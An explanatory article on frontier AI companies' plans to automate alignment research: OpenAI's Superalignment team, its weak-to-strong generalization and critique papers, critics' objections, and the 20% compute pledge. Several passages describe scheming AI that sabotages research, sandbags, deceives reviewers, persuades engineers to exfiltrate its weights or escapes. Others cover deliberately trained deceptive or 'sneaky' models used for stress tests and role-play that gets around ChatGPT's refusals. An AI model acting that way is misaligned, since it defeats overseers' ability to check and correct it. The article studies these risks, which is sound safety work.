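# Frontier AI companies' plans to automate alignment research, and how they have been carried out

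## The idea of having AI do alignment research

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to work out how to make other, usually more capable, AI systems safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, all count on it to some extent. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, while capabilities research makes them able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. In practice the two overlap considerably, because both consist largely of writing code, training models and measuring how they behave.

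### Why human supervision runs out

The *Fortune* article *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022) described the alignment problem as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what humans want. Programmers write out the steps that ordinary software follows, but a language model learns its behavior from enormous quantities of text, and its developers have to correct that behavior afterwards. While models are weak, a failed correction mostly means a bad answer. The stakes are higher with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of important tasks. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) argued that, without substantial action to prevent it, AGI would probably pursue goals that people would find very undesirable, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

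In 2022, OpenAI corrected its models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that should score well. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT, which the company had tuned this way, to an untuned model a hundred times larger. The tuning took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3's initial training. InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions and sometimes gave untrue answers.

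Even with more feedback, the method depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, training rewards whatever looks right to them. OpenAI's example of a task people struggle with was finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper. Checking also gets harder as AI systems produce more work. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with Filan, Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's alignment researchers, said that if AI systems do the work of millions of people, nobody will be able to look at all of it, and reviewers will miss important bugs.

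Researchers have tried to extend human judgment through scalable oversight, a family of methods, often using AI assistance, that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. OpenAI trained a model to criticize its own summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found 50 percent more flaws on average. In recursive reward modeling, the version OpenAI favored, a person with an AI assistant supervises the training of a new system on a harder task. That system becomes the next assistant, and the process repeats. However, OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would work at every level of capability, and that finding one was probably very difficult.

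### The proposal of 2022

In the same August 2022 statement, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu said OpenAI would respond to that difficulty by building and aligning a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. The system would look for the methods that people had not found. Leike had made the case for this in March of that year in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In product development, a minimal viable product (MVP) is the smallest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's alignment MVP is an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to help people find better alignment techniques than they have.

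In July 2023, shortly after OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to carry out the plan, Leike explained to Filan how the plan would work. Developers first need a model smart enough to do the research, which he expected capabilities work to produce anyway. They then have to train it to do alignment research honestly and check that it isn't pretending. He wanted to check this with tests that were not used in training, such as examining the model's internal workings for signs of deception. Once developers trust the system, they can run many copies of it, because adding researchers then means adding chips. The copies would start by aligning their own next version, which would align the version after that, rather than starting with superintelligence, a system vastly smarter than people.

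He wanted the system to take over 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research. The figure is so high because the share of work left to people limits how much AI can increase a team's output. Even infinitely fast AI could only double output if people still had to do half the work, and could increase it at most a hundredfold if they had to do one percent.

The plan has changed little since. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as a leading proposal. In the paper's version, developers first confirm that AI agents are not secretly working against them, then have the agents do the experimental work. The agents next help assemble the safety evidence for each new generation of AI, and they take over primary responsibility once they outperform people at every relevant task.

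### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the case for the plan needs four claims:

1. AI systems can do alignment research.
2. People, with help from AI, can check such research more easily than they could produce it.
3. The first system that is useful for this need not be smarter than people, so existing methods may be enough to align it.
4. The system's labor will go to alignment, in sufficient quantity, before anyone builds something much more dangerous.

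In 2022, the evidence that alignment research could be automated was mostly the progress of language models. OpenAI observed that many alignment tasks involve working with text or code, and that language models already have a great deal of knowledge about human values from training on internet text. It conceded that its models were not yet capable enough. Filan pressed Leike on a harder part of the job, deciding what to work on next, which seems to require a view of the whole problem. Leike proposed breaking research into small tasks, including the broader goal in the instructions for each, and having people rate whether a suggested direction looked better than their own ideas, which makes the plan depend heavily on the raters.

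The most disputed question is whether checking work is easier than producing it. Leike's fullest case that it is easier appears in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He notes that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and that computer science has a large class of problems whose solutions appear far easier to verify than to find. His closest analogy is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each), yet in an experiment with separate committees the reviewers agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62 percent of the time. Reviewers who agree may also share a blind spot. Leike claimed only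 that the evidence favored his view, and he named exceptions, including research by an adversary. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would approve the code.

A critic in the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that searching for proposals that look good to a reviewer also means searching for proposals that fool the reviewer. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible texts would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals and 2^100 of those are correct, then only one promising proposal in 2^100 is correct, and selecting harder for proposals that look promising does nothing to find it. As a defender pointed out, this argument would also imply that human researchers can't make progress, and they sometimes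 do. The critic answered that people can judge their own proposals partly by inspecting the reasoning that produced them, and that they have much less to go on when the author is an AI.

Leike also argued that if nobody can recognize a good alignment proposal, human researchers are stuck too, because they could never persuade anyone to adopt theirs. One commenter worried instead that people are too easily persuaded by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Both may be right about different kinds of research. A defender of the idea in the same thread placed alignment somewhere between mathematics, where checking is easy, and fields that rely on complicated judgment.

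The plan relies on the claim that a modest system would be enough, which distinguishes it from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Leike noted that an automated alignment researcher could work without internet access, persistent memory or long-range goals, and could be worse than people at most things outside its field. The main objection, which OpenAI's statement lists among the plan's limitations, is that the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without better alignment than anyone has achieved.

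### How the strategy can fail

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up these doubts in April 2025 in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which sets a higher bar than OpenAI had. His alignment MVP is an AI that performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks there is "a real shot" at getting there safely, and groups the ways of failing under evaluation, scheming and resources. Carlsmith was a senior advisor at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, so he is not disinterested, though most of the essay is about what could go wrong.

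Evaluation fails when people cannot tell good research from bad. The AI may appeal to its reviewers' biases, cheat on their tests, or produce work they cannot understand. How likely this is depends on the type of research. The success of some work can be measured by a number. Other work resembles ordinary science, where experiments and predictions keep interpretation in check, and Carlsmith puts a large part of alignment research in this category. He calls the rest conceptual, which includes overall strategies, accounts of how a future system might become dangerous, and other work that people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. People have a poor record on such questions, so he would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods of checking. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see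 whether physicists from other specialties can recover the results with the model's help. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, and argue that even AI with no hidden agenda could produce safety assessments that are persuasive and badly wrong.

Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean that an AI works against its developers in order to gain power. It might sabotage research, hold back good work it could do, or try to escape. Ordinary review is a weak defense because a reviewer who catches honest mistakes may miss deliberate ones. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and hoped that the first systems able to do alignment research would resemble them. If not, developers might detect and prevent scheming, or use systems they do not trust to produce work they can check rigorously. He calls this last option scary and would accept it only as a stopgap.

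Resources can run short at two points. Before a company has a capable automated researcher, it may lack examples to train one on, because alignment is a young field with few experts, or it may never do the tedious engineering required. Afterwards, it may give the system too little compute, staff or attention from its leaders, or too little time before capabilities research overtakes it. Carlsmith admits that he has no clever remedy. Companies have to invest the resources and hold back capabilities research long enough to use them. Resource allocation is also what outsiders can most easily track. Nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced model is not scheming, but a company can publish how many chips it gave to each team.

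### The same labor can serve either purpose

An AI system that can design, run and interpret alignment experiments can also run experiments that make models more powerful. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Leike's acknowledgment from March 2022 that a system very like an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. The critique predicts that product incentives will push companies to use their research tools for "speeding up everything, not just alignment work". Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a contest between two feedback loops. In one, capable AI drives further gains in capabilities. In the other, safe access to capable AI improves people's ability to handle the next system. The second loop has to outpace or restrain the first.

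When Filan raised the matter, Leike answered that far more people already work on capabilities than on alignment, so if automation benefits both groups equally, the smaller one gains more. This holds if both groups receive the same amount of AI labor (research and engineering work done by AI systems), but not if AI multiplies their productivity by the same factor. In a company with 100 capabilities researchers and 10 alignment researchers, giving each group AI labor worth 1,000 people would reduce the imbalance from ten to one to roughly 1.1 to one. Making everyone a hundred times as productive would leave it at ten to one. The outcome depends on how the company divides its compute, since compute is the main limit on AI labor.

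Several factors push that division toward capabilities. Success there is easier to measure and sell. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that revenue from AI is ultimately an objective measure of capabilities, whereas assessing alignment depends on fallible human judgment. The reader adds that researchers can start again after a failed capabilities project. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026), also argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment. However, Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments, although studies of how initial training shapes a model could need a lot.

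Leike also held that an automated alignment researcher does not need to be efficient, because it does not have to compete in a market. But the company could otherwise use the same chips to serve paying customers or to train a model to match a rival's. A company that devotes many hours of chip time to alignment needs either some reason to believe that it will not fall behind, or a rule that binds it even if it does.

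The fourth claim in the argument is therefore about companies, and no experiment on a model can establish it. Assessing it requires knowing what each company promised, whether the promise was specific enough for anyone to check, and how much compute, staff and AI labor the company then provided. It also requires knowing what kept those resources from going to capabilities research when competitors and customers wanted them too.

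## OpenAI's Superalignment plan and its results

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), which Leike wrote with Ilya Sutskever, announced a team to pursue the idea. The team would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led it with Leike and made this work his main research focus. OpenAI also pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the effort.

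Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way of controlling it. They focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were unsure how fast AI would develop and wanted to prepare for the harder case.

The team was small for its task. Leike told Filan that it had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year, and he doubted it would pass 100 before the deadline. It grew out of the half of OpenAI's earlier alignment group that worked on problems future systems would pose, and it kept that focus. The other half had worked on then-current models such as GPT-4. After ChatGPT became a large product, that work spread to other teams, where probably more than a hundred people worked on it.

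### Training, validation and stress tests

The team planned for its first automated alignment researcher to have roughly human ability. To align it, the team would develop a training method that still worked on tasks people struggle to judge, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole process.

Scalable oversight was one part of the training method. People would still see only a fraction of a system's work, so OpenAI also wanted to know how a model behaves in the cases nobody checks, which machine learning researchers call generalization. Leike had originally hoped to avoid depending on generalization by making sure that the cases people checked were a fair sample of the rest. He had reason to be wary of it, since he did not think anyone could explain why OpenAI's models generalized in one case and not in another. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages even though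 OpenAI had fine-tuned it almost entirely on English. ChatGPT had learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, but users could often get around this by asking it to play a role.

To validate the model, OpenAI would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal computations. Researchers call the study of those computations interpretability. Leike thought alignment might succeed without interpretability, and that interpretability would not be enough by itself. He still thought it would be crazy not to try, since researchers can record and alter every value inside a network. He thought interpretability had not yet produced a decisive result on language models. He would have been impressed if it had revealed something new about a GPT-4-sized reward model, which predicts human ratings during training.

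For the stress tests, OpenAI planned to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Leike suspected that models would find it hard to lie consistently under every kind of questioning, and he wanted to find out how much help a model would need to do it. The hidden goals would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a computer command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting inside and shaking your hand. He would not train a model to copy itself out of the company's computers, in case it succeeded.

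### What the system would do, and how people would check it

Leike divided alignment research into ordinary machine learning engineering, such as coding and running experiments, and the decisions particular to alignment, such as which experiment would most improve scalable oversight. He expected the whole field to automate the engineering. His team's job was to automate the decisions, and he meant this to speed up alignment more than capabilities. However, automating the engineering would help capabilities researchers just as much, and the decisions left to his team were where experts agreed least about what good work looks like.

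"Human-level" was a loose term for such a system, since language models already knew more facts than any person but were worse than people at arithmetic. Leike proposed directly comparing how much a model could help with alignment research and how well it could deceive people, get past security, or persuade an engineer to send its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) somewhere else. The plan depended on a model becoming good at the research before it became good at escaping, and Leike said that which would come first was an empirical question.

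Leike wanted to measure oversight with a kind of randomized trial. Researchers take an answer, insert a subtle flaw, and show a reviewer either the original or the flawed version. If reviewers with an AI assistant catch the flaw more often than reviewers without one, the assistant helps. The trial works even when no expert knows the ideal answer, because the researchers know which flaw they inserted. Leike preferred this to experiments in which specialists check whether an AI has fooled laypeople, because specialists make mistakes, and when his team gave AI assistance to people who could not program, those people did not know what to ask.

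The same pairs of answers can show whether an assistant reports the problems it can detect. Researchers train one copy of the model to tell the sound answer from the flawed one, and ask another copy to write a criticism. If, for example, the first copy is right 90 percent of the time, but the criticisms would lead a reader to the right verdict only 60 percent of the time, the model can detect many flaws that its criticisms leave out. OpenAI called the difference between these two rates the discriminator-critique gap. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring, because a model that can plant a bug in code should also be able to point out one that another copy planted.

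Filan suggested that this could be circular, because if people reward criticisms that sound right to them, they may train an assistant that only makes them better at finding things that sound wrong. Leike agreed that this was one of the main open questions and withdrew the term "ground truth" for the inserted flaws. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the assistant exposed it. He also suggested training one automated researcher through scalable oversight and another through generalization, then having each check the other's answers.

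### What would count as success

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the announcement that solving the problem would include providing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. Leike accepted that his team could not be the judge, because it would be assessing its own company's models and people easily persuade themselves of what suits them. He wanted independent auditors to check the methods and the models.

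The deadline was mid-2027, and it covered the alignment of superintelligence itself as well as the automated researcher. Leike said the team should know within two years which techniques it would use to align the researcher, and should have mostly finished the researcher within three. This schedule assumed that capabilities research would produce a good enough model. The team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it not smart enough to be very useful. Leike reasoned that if capabilities progress stalled, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

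Leike was less definite about what OpenAI would do if the project failed. He said that if capable models arrived and his team had not aligned them, the company would have to tell the public, and might then look for more time or a different approach. He worried more about an ambiguous result. He imagined a system that could earn a billion dollars a week and was probably safe, while a few experts still had doubts and asked for repeated delays. He proposed getting much better at measuring alignment, so that there would be less to argue about. That would help only if the measurements were clear, and he gave no rule for what OpenAI would do if they weren't.

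He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85 percent, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. A play-money prediction market gave the team a 15 percent chance, but as Leike pointed out, that figure was for success within four years, which is a harder test.

### The objections of 2023

Some critics thought OpenAI should stop building more capable systems until it knew how to control them. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued for this that July in an opinion piece for The Information, "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". He also praised the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* (2023), a critique that collected other researchers' reactions, quotes him calling the announcement "awesome" and more than any competitor was doing. But when the psychologist Geoffrey Miller demanded a binding promise to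 abandon capabilities research if the four years ended without a solution, Shapira called that the obvious next step.

OpenAI's announcement contained no such promise. Mowshowitz thought the team's existence implied one, since a company that admits it cannot control a system should presumably not build it. But he thought making the promise binding would give OpenAI a reason to fool itself into declaring the problem solved.

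Other critics doubted that anyone could trust the AI meant to do the aligning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, had already rejected OpenAI's 2022 plan. His colleague Rob Bensinger reported in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares saw the plan as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They still praised OpenAI for publishing a plan at all, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

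After the team's launch, Yudkowsky asked Leike how he would know if the work was failing or going too slowly. Leike answered that the team would track progress on each line of research, see how well GPT-5's alignment went, and watch how fast the technology developed. Mowshowitz found the reliance on GPT-5 alarming, because methods that work on a model whose answers people can judge can fail on one whose answers they can't. OpenAI had made a similar point about its existing methods. Success with GPT-5 would have been little evidence that the methods would work on superintelligence, although failure would have been a clear warning.

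Mowshowitz also compared a chain of AI systems, each aligning its successor, to a game of telephone in which errors accumulate. He expected automated searches for bad behavior to make matters worse in one respect, because they would remove only the kinds of misalignment they could detect. A commenter disagreed about the chain, arguing that a misaligned model with human-level ability would have reason to lie only about particular things that people find hard to verify, and would struggle to coordinate its lies across many copies. The commenter added that as long as people could get useful work out of the model, they could recover some of the lost alignment.

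Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Reuters that developers have to solve alignment before they build human-level AI, or they will not control it. Leike replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that making a human-level system aligned enough to do the research is much easier than solving the problem permanently. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was no more than human-level. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a forum essay on the plan, says it can succeed only if aligning the automated researcher is easier than aligning AGI in general.

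Alignment research may be an unusually bad job for an AI that nobody fully trusts. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's critique noted that such an AI would have to study deception, human blind spots and ways of hiding thoughts from interpretability tools, while an AI that designed machines would not. The reply was that outdoing existing alignment research would require a much less capable model than, say, inventing the advanced technology needed to stop everyone else from building AGI, and that the model's lower intelligence mattered more than the dangerous subject.

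Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop several of the ideas behind the plan, was less pessimistic. He thought AI systems could plausibly contribute huge amounts of research before a takeover became a serious risk. He worried about how developers would reward them. Developers lose much of the benefit of a smarter system if people approve only proposals they understand, but rewarding results gives the system a reason to seize control of whatever measures them. Christiano wasn't sure how Leike meant to balance the two approaches, and expected any real system to mix them.

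Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum LessWrong, predicted that OpenAI's culture would push the team toward work with immediate commercial value. Leike said that some of the team's work, such as scalable oversight, would have commercial value, but that most of it, including interpretability and generalization, probably would not. Habryka welcomed the intention but did not trust the company to keep to it. The team's largest published study was on generalization, which is consistent with what Leike had said.

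### Weak-to-strong generalization

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) appeared on December 14, 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) described it as the Superalignment team's first research paper. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so as a substitute, the study used a small language model to supervise a much larger one and checked whether the larger model could do better than its supervisor.

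There are reasons to expect either outcome. Training pushes the large model to reproduce the small model's labels, including the mistakes, and with unlimited data it would copy the small model exactly. But the large model has already learned a great deal from text. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only need to indicate which task to perform, and a few wrong ones may not matter much.

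For each task, the researchers trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, which made it the weak supervisor, and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling of what it could do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

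PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, the student's is 81 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 0.7. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap, so if the ceiling in this example were 62 percent, a PGR of 0.7 would mean an improvement of only 1.4 points.

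The models all came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained on large amounts of text. The largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. "GPT-2-level" refers to one of the small models in this family, not to GPT-2 itself. There were three kinds of task: 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, chess puzzles that required finding the best move, and predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred. The last was the closest to how companies align their products, because reward models also predict people's preferences.

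Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task. On the language questions, they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and for any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Students did worst at predicting preferences, where they usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

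The researchers improved the results on each kind of task with a different method. On the language questions, they added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. When the two models were close in size, it made little difference or made the results worse. In chess, it helped to use a series of models of intermediate size, each training the next. This was a small version of the chain of successors that OpenAI hoped to build. The same method brought only small gains on the language questions in early trials and none on preferences. For preferences, the researchers first trained the student to continue the conversations without showing it which answers people liked, which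 raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

The students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR on the language questions by 15 points, but finding the peak requires correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model.

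The main reason for caution about the results is that students copied more of their supervisors' errors when those errors were easier to copy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones did, apparently because one model's errors are hard for another to predict. But a superhuman model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human errors, and so more likely to copy them. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, which made imitation trivial. This condition may most resemble the real problem. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, the method that had worked best, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

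The researchers also warned that their models had been trained on text by people who could already do the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in any such text. A side experiment gave some reassurance. In it, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a model that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and that model still did substantially better than AlexNet. But the researchers did not test complicated written work, or train an assistant against one of their reward models to see whether it would learn to exploit the reward model's flaws.

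According to an appendix, an alignment plan based on this method would have to assume that models fresh from their initial training are not already deceiving their developers, that the first systems able to automate alignment research are only moderately superhuman, and that AI improves gradually enough for people to use those systems before far more capable ones arrive. Leike had told Filan five months earlier that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves very rapidly, was reasonably likely, and that thousands of years' worth of automated research every week might be the only way to keep up. The appendix is also relevant to Leahy's question to Leike, because it shows that Leike and his co-authors expected the first automated researcher to be superhuman in important respects, and so harder to supervise than the phrase "roughly human-level" had suggested.

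Later theoretical work supported some of these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how far a student model's errors can fall, which depend on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and too much training on its labels harms the student's performance. In 2026, researchers gave AI systems the problem of weak-to-strong generalization to work on.

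### Other research, and how far the plan got

OpenAI ended the team in May 2024, and several of its projects came out afterwards. In June 2024 McAleese and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which extended the earlier work on AI-written criticism from summaries to code. They trained a model on programs that people had inserted bugs into, much as Leike had described. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it made this mistake less often than the model did alone.

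In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, published that July, Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems in ways that a small model could check. At times they told the large model to be "sneaky" and produce wrong solutions that the small one would accept, then trained the small one to reject them. People also became better at checking the helpful solutions. This result is directly relevant to whether checking work can stay easier than producing it, though most alignment research lacks the definite answers of school mathematics.

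OpenAI began working on validation before the Superalignment team existed. In May 2023 it published a method in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2 responds to, and a language model scored the explanations. Leike told Filan that most of the explanations were not very good, partly because a single neuron often helps represent many unrelated concepts. Gao and colleagues addressed that problem in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gao and colleagues extracted 16 million features from GPT-4, but many were still hard to interpret. The features also left out some information, so when GPT-4 ran on activity reconstructed from them, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

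In December 2023, OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants, with support from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for academics, nonprofits, individual researchers and graduate students working on aligning superhuman AI. The grants supported human researchers, so they did little directly to automate alignment research.

The team therefore made real progress on training methods, some on validation tools, and much less on stress tests. The sneaky solutions and inserted bugs were deliberate attempts to fool a checker, but none of these papers reports training a broadly misaligned model and running the full set of safeguards against it. The team also could not have tested a complete process, because it never had an automated alignment researcher to test. Under Leike's schedule, the team should have settled on its techniques by the summer of 2025, but OpenAI closed it more than a year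 earlier.

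## The 20% compute pledge and the end of the team

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team ten months after announcing it. Much of the dispute about the team's end concerns OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported Leike's remark on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

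About two weeks later he explained to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, what the compute was for. He said that simple ideas in machine learning had often worked once researchers ran them at large scale, and he expected this to be partly true of alignment. More compute would give human reviewers more AI assistance and let researchers apply an automated interpretability method to the whole of the largest model. OpenAI would need the most compute at the end, when it had an automated alignment researcher and wanted to run it as much as possible.

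### What the wording left open

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to safety work. Leike told Wiblin that this meant everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had ordered. The announcement gave no figure for either, so readers could not tell how much compute the pledge covered. Chips that OpenAI ordered after July 2023 were excluded.

Some descriptions of the pledge did not make this limit clear. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources. One of his listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison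 was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would multiply by a lot more than three. He added that nobody had forced the company to promise anything. But if alignment has to keep up with capabilities, the listener's comparison is the relevant one.

The phrase "over the next four years" has at least two readings. OpenAI might have meant to devote a fifth of its July 2023 chips to alignment for the whole period, or to spread a fifth of what those chips could do in one year over all four, which is only a quarter as much. A person familiar with the team's work told Jeremy Kahn that the team never found out which reading was right (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, *Fortune*, 2024). The same person thought the wording would even allow OpenAI to provide 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

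OpenAI was also unclear about who would receive the compute. At the top of the announcement, it said that it was starting a team and dedicating the compute "to this effort". Further down, it said that the compute was for solving superintelligence alignment and that it expected many teams to contribute. When Leike spoke to Filan, he left open whether the compute was for his team alone. He told Wiblin plainly that it was not necessarily for his team. He said his team might develop a method and then leave another group, with more experience of large systems, to use most of the compute running it.

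OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse, bias and other harms. On a natural reading, the 20 percent did not include compute for that existing work.

The announcement did not name an executive to allocate the compute, set a minimum for any year, or assign anyone to check that the pledge was kept. OpenAI wanted outside experts to be convinced before it called the alignment problem solved, but it did not arrange a similar outside check on the compute pledge.

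### What the pledge was worth

The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and its chip capacity then tripled every year, a pledge of 20 units a year would be 20 percent of capacity in the first year and 0.7 percent in the fourth. If OpenAI instead meant 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, alignment would get 5 units a year, and its share would fall from 5 percent to 0.2 percent.

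OpenAI's electricity capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. The amount of computing grew faster because newer chips do more computing for the same power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and estimates about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly four times as many each year. Since OpenAI promised computing and not electricity, fourfold growth is the better guide. The table shows both rates.

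| Year of the pledge | Fleet if it triples yearly | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | Fleet if it quadruples yearly | 20 units a year | 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 1,600 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 6,400 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A fleet that triples annually provides 4,000 units over the four years. At that growth rate, the pledge came to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute for the period if the company meant 20 units a year, or 0.5 percent if it meant 5. If the fleet quadruples annually, the figures are about 0.9 and 0.2 percent.

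The growth estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) contains two methods for estimating OpenAI's computing capacity. The one based on the company's power figures implies that capacity grew about 4.5 times during 2025, while the one based on its reported spending on cloud services implies a little over three times. The last row of the table also depends on growth still under way. According to Epoch AI, some outside forecasters expect OpenAI to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would continue the trend.

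The purchase orders are a bigger uncertainty, and counting them makes OpenAI's pledge look larger. Friar wrote that securing computing capacity takes commitments "made years in advance", so by July 2023 OpenAI may already have ordered much of what it would run later. If its orders covered only the capacity it had at the end of 2023, a fifth was equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, or just over 1 percent of the fleet two years later. If they covered everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth was about 80,000, or nearly 5 percent. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer without knowing the total from which the fifth was calculated.

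Waiting would also reduce the share of its chips that a company had to give up. A company that owed 20 units in total and delivered 2 in each of the first three years would have to deliver the other 14 in the fourth. If its fleet tripled every year, 14 units would by then be about half a percent of it. Late delivery would have suited Leike's plan in one respect, since he expected to need the most compute at the end. But his automated researchers would have run on a tiny share of the chips, while capabilities researchers could have used many more.

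Leike told Wiblin he was fairly confident that the team could make a strong case for more than the pledged 20 percent if it had a good plan for using it. If solving alignment only required asking for more chips, he thought, "we've mostly won".

### What the team received

Within months, according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI was refusing the team's requests for chips. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which the company revised every quarter.

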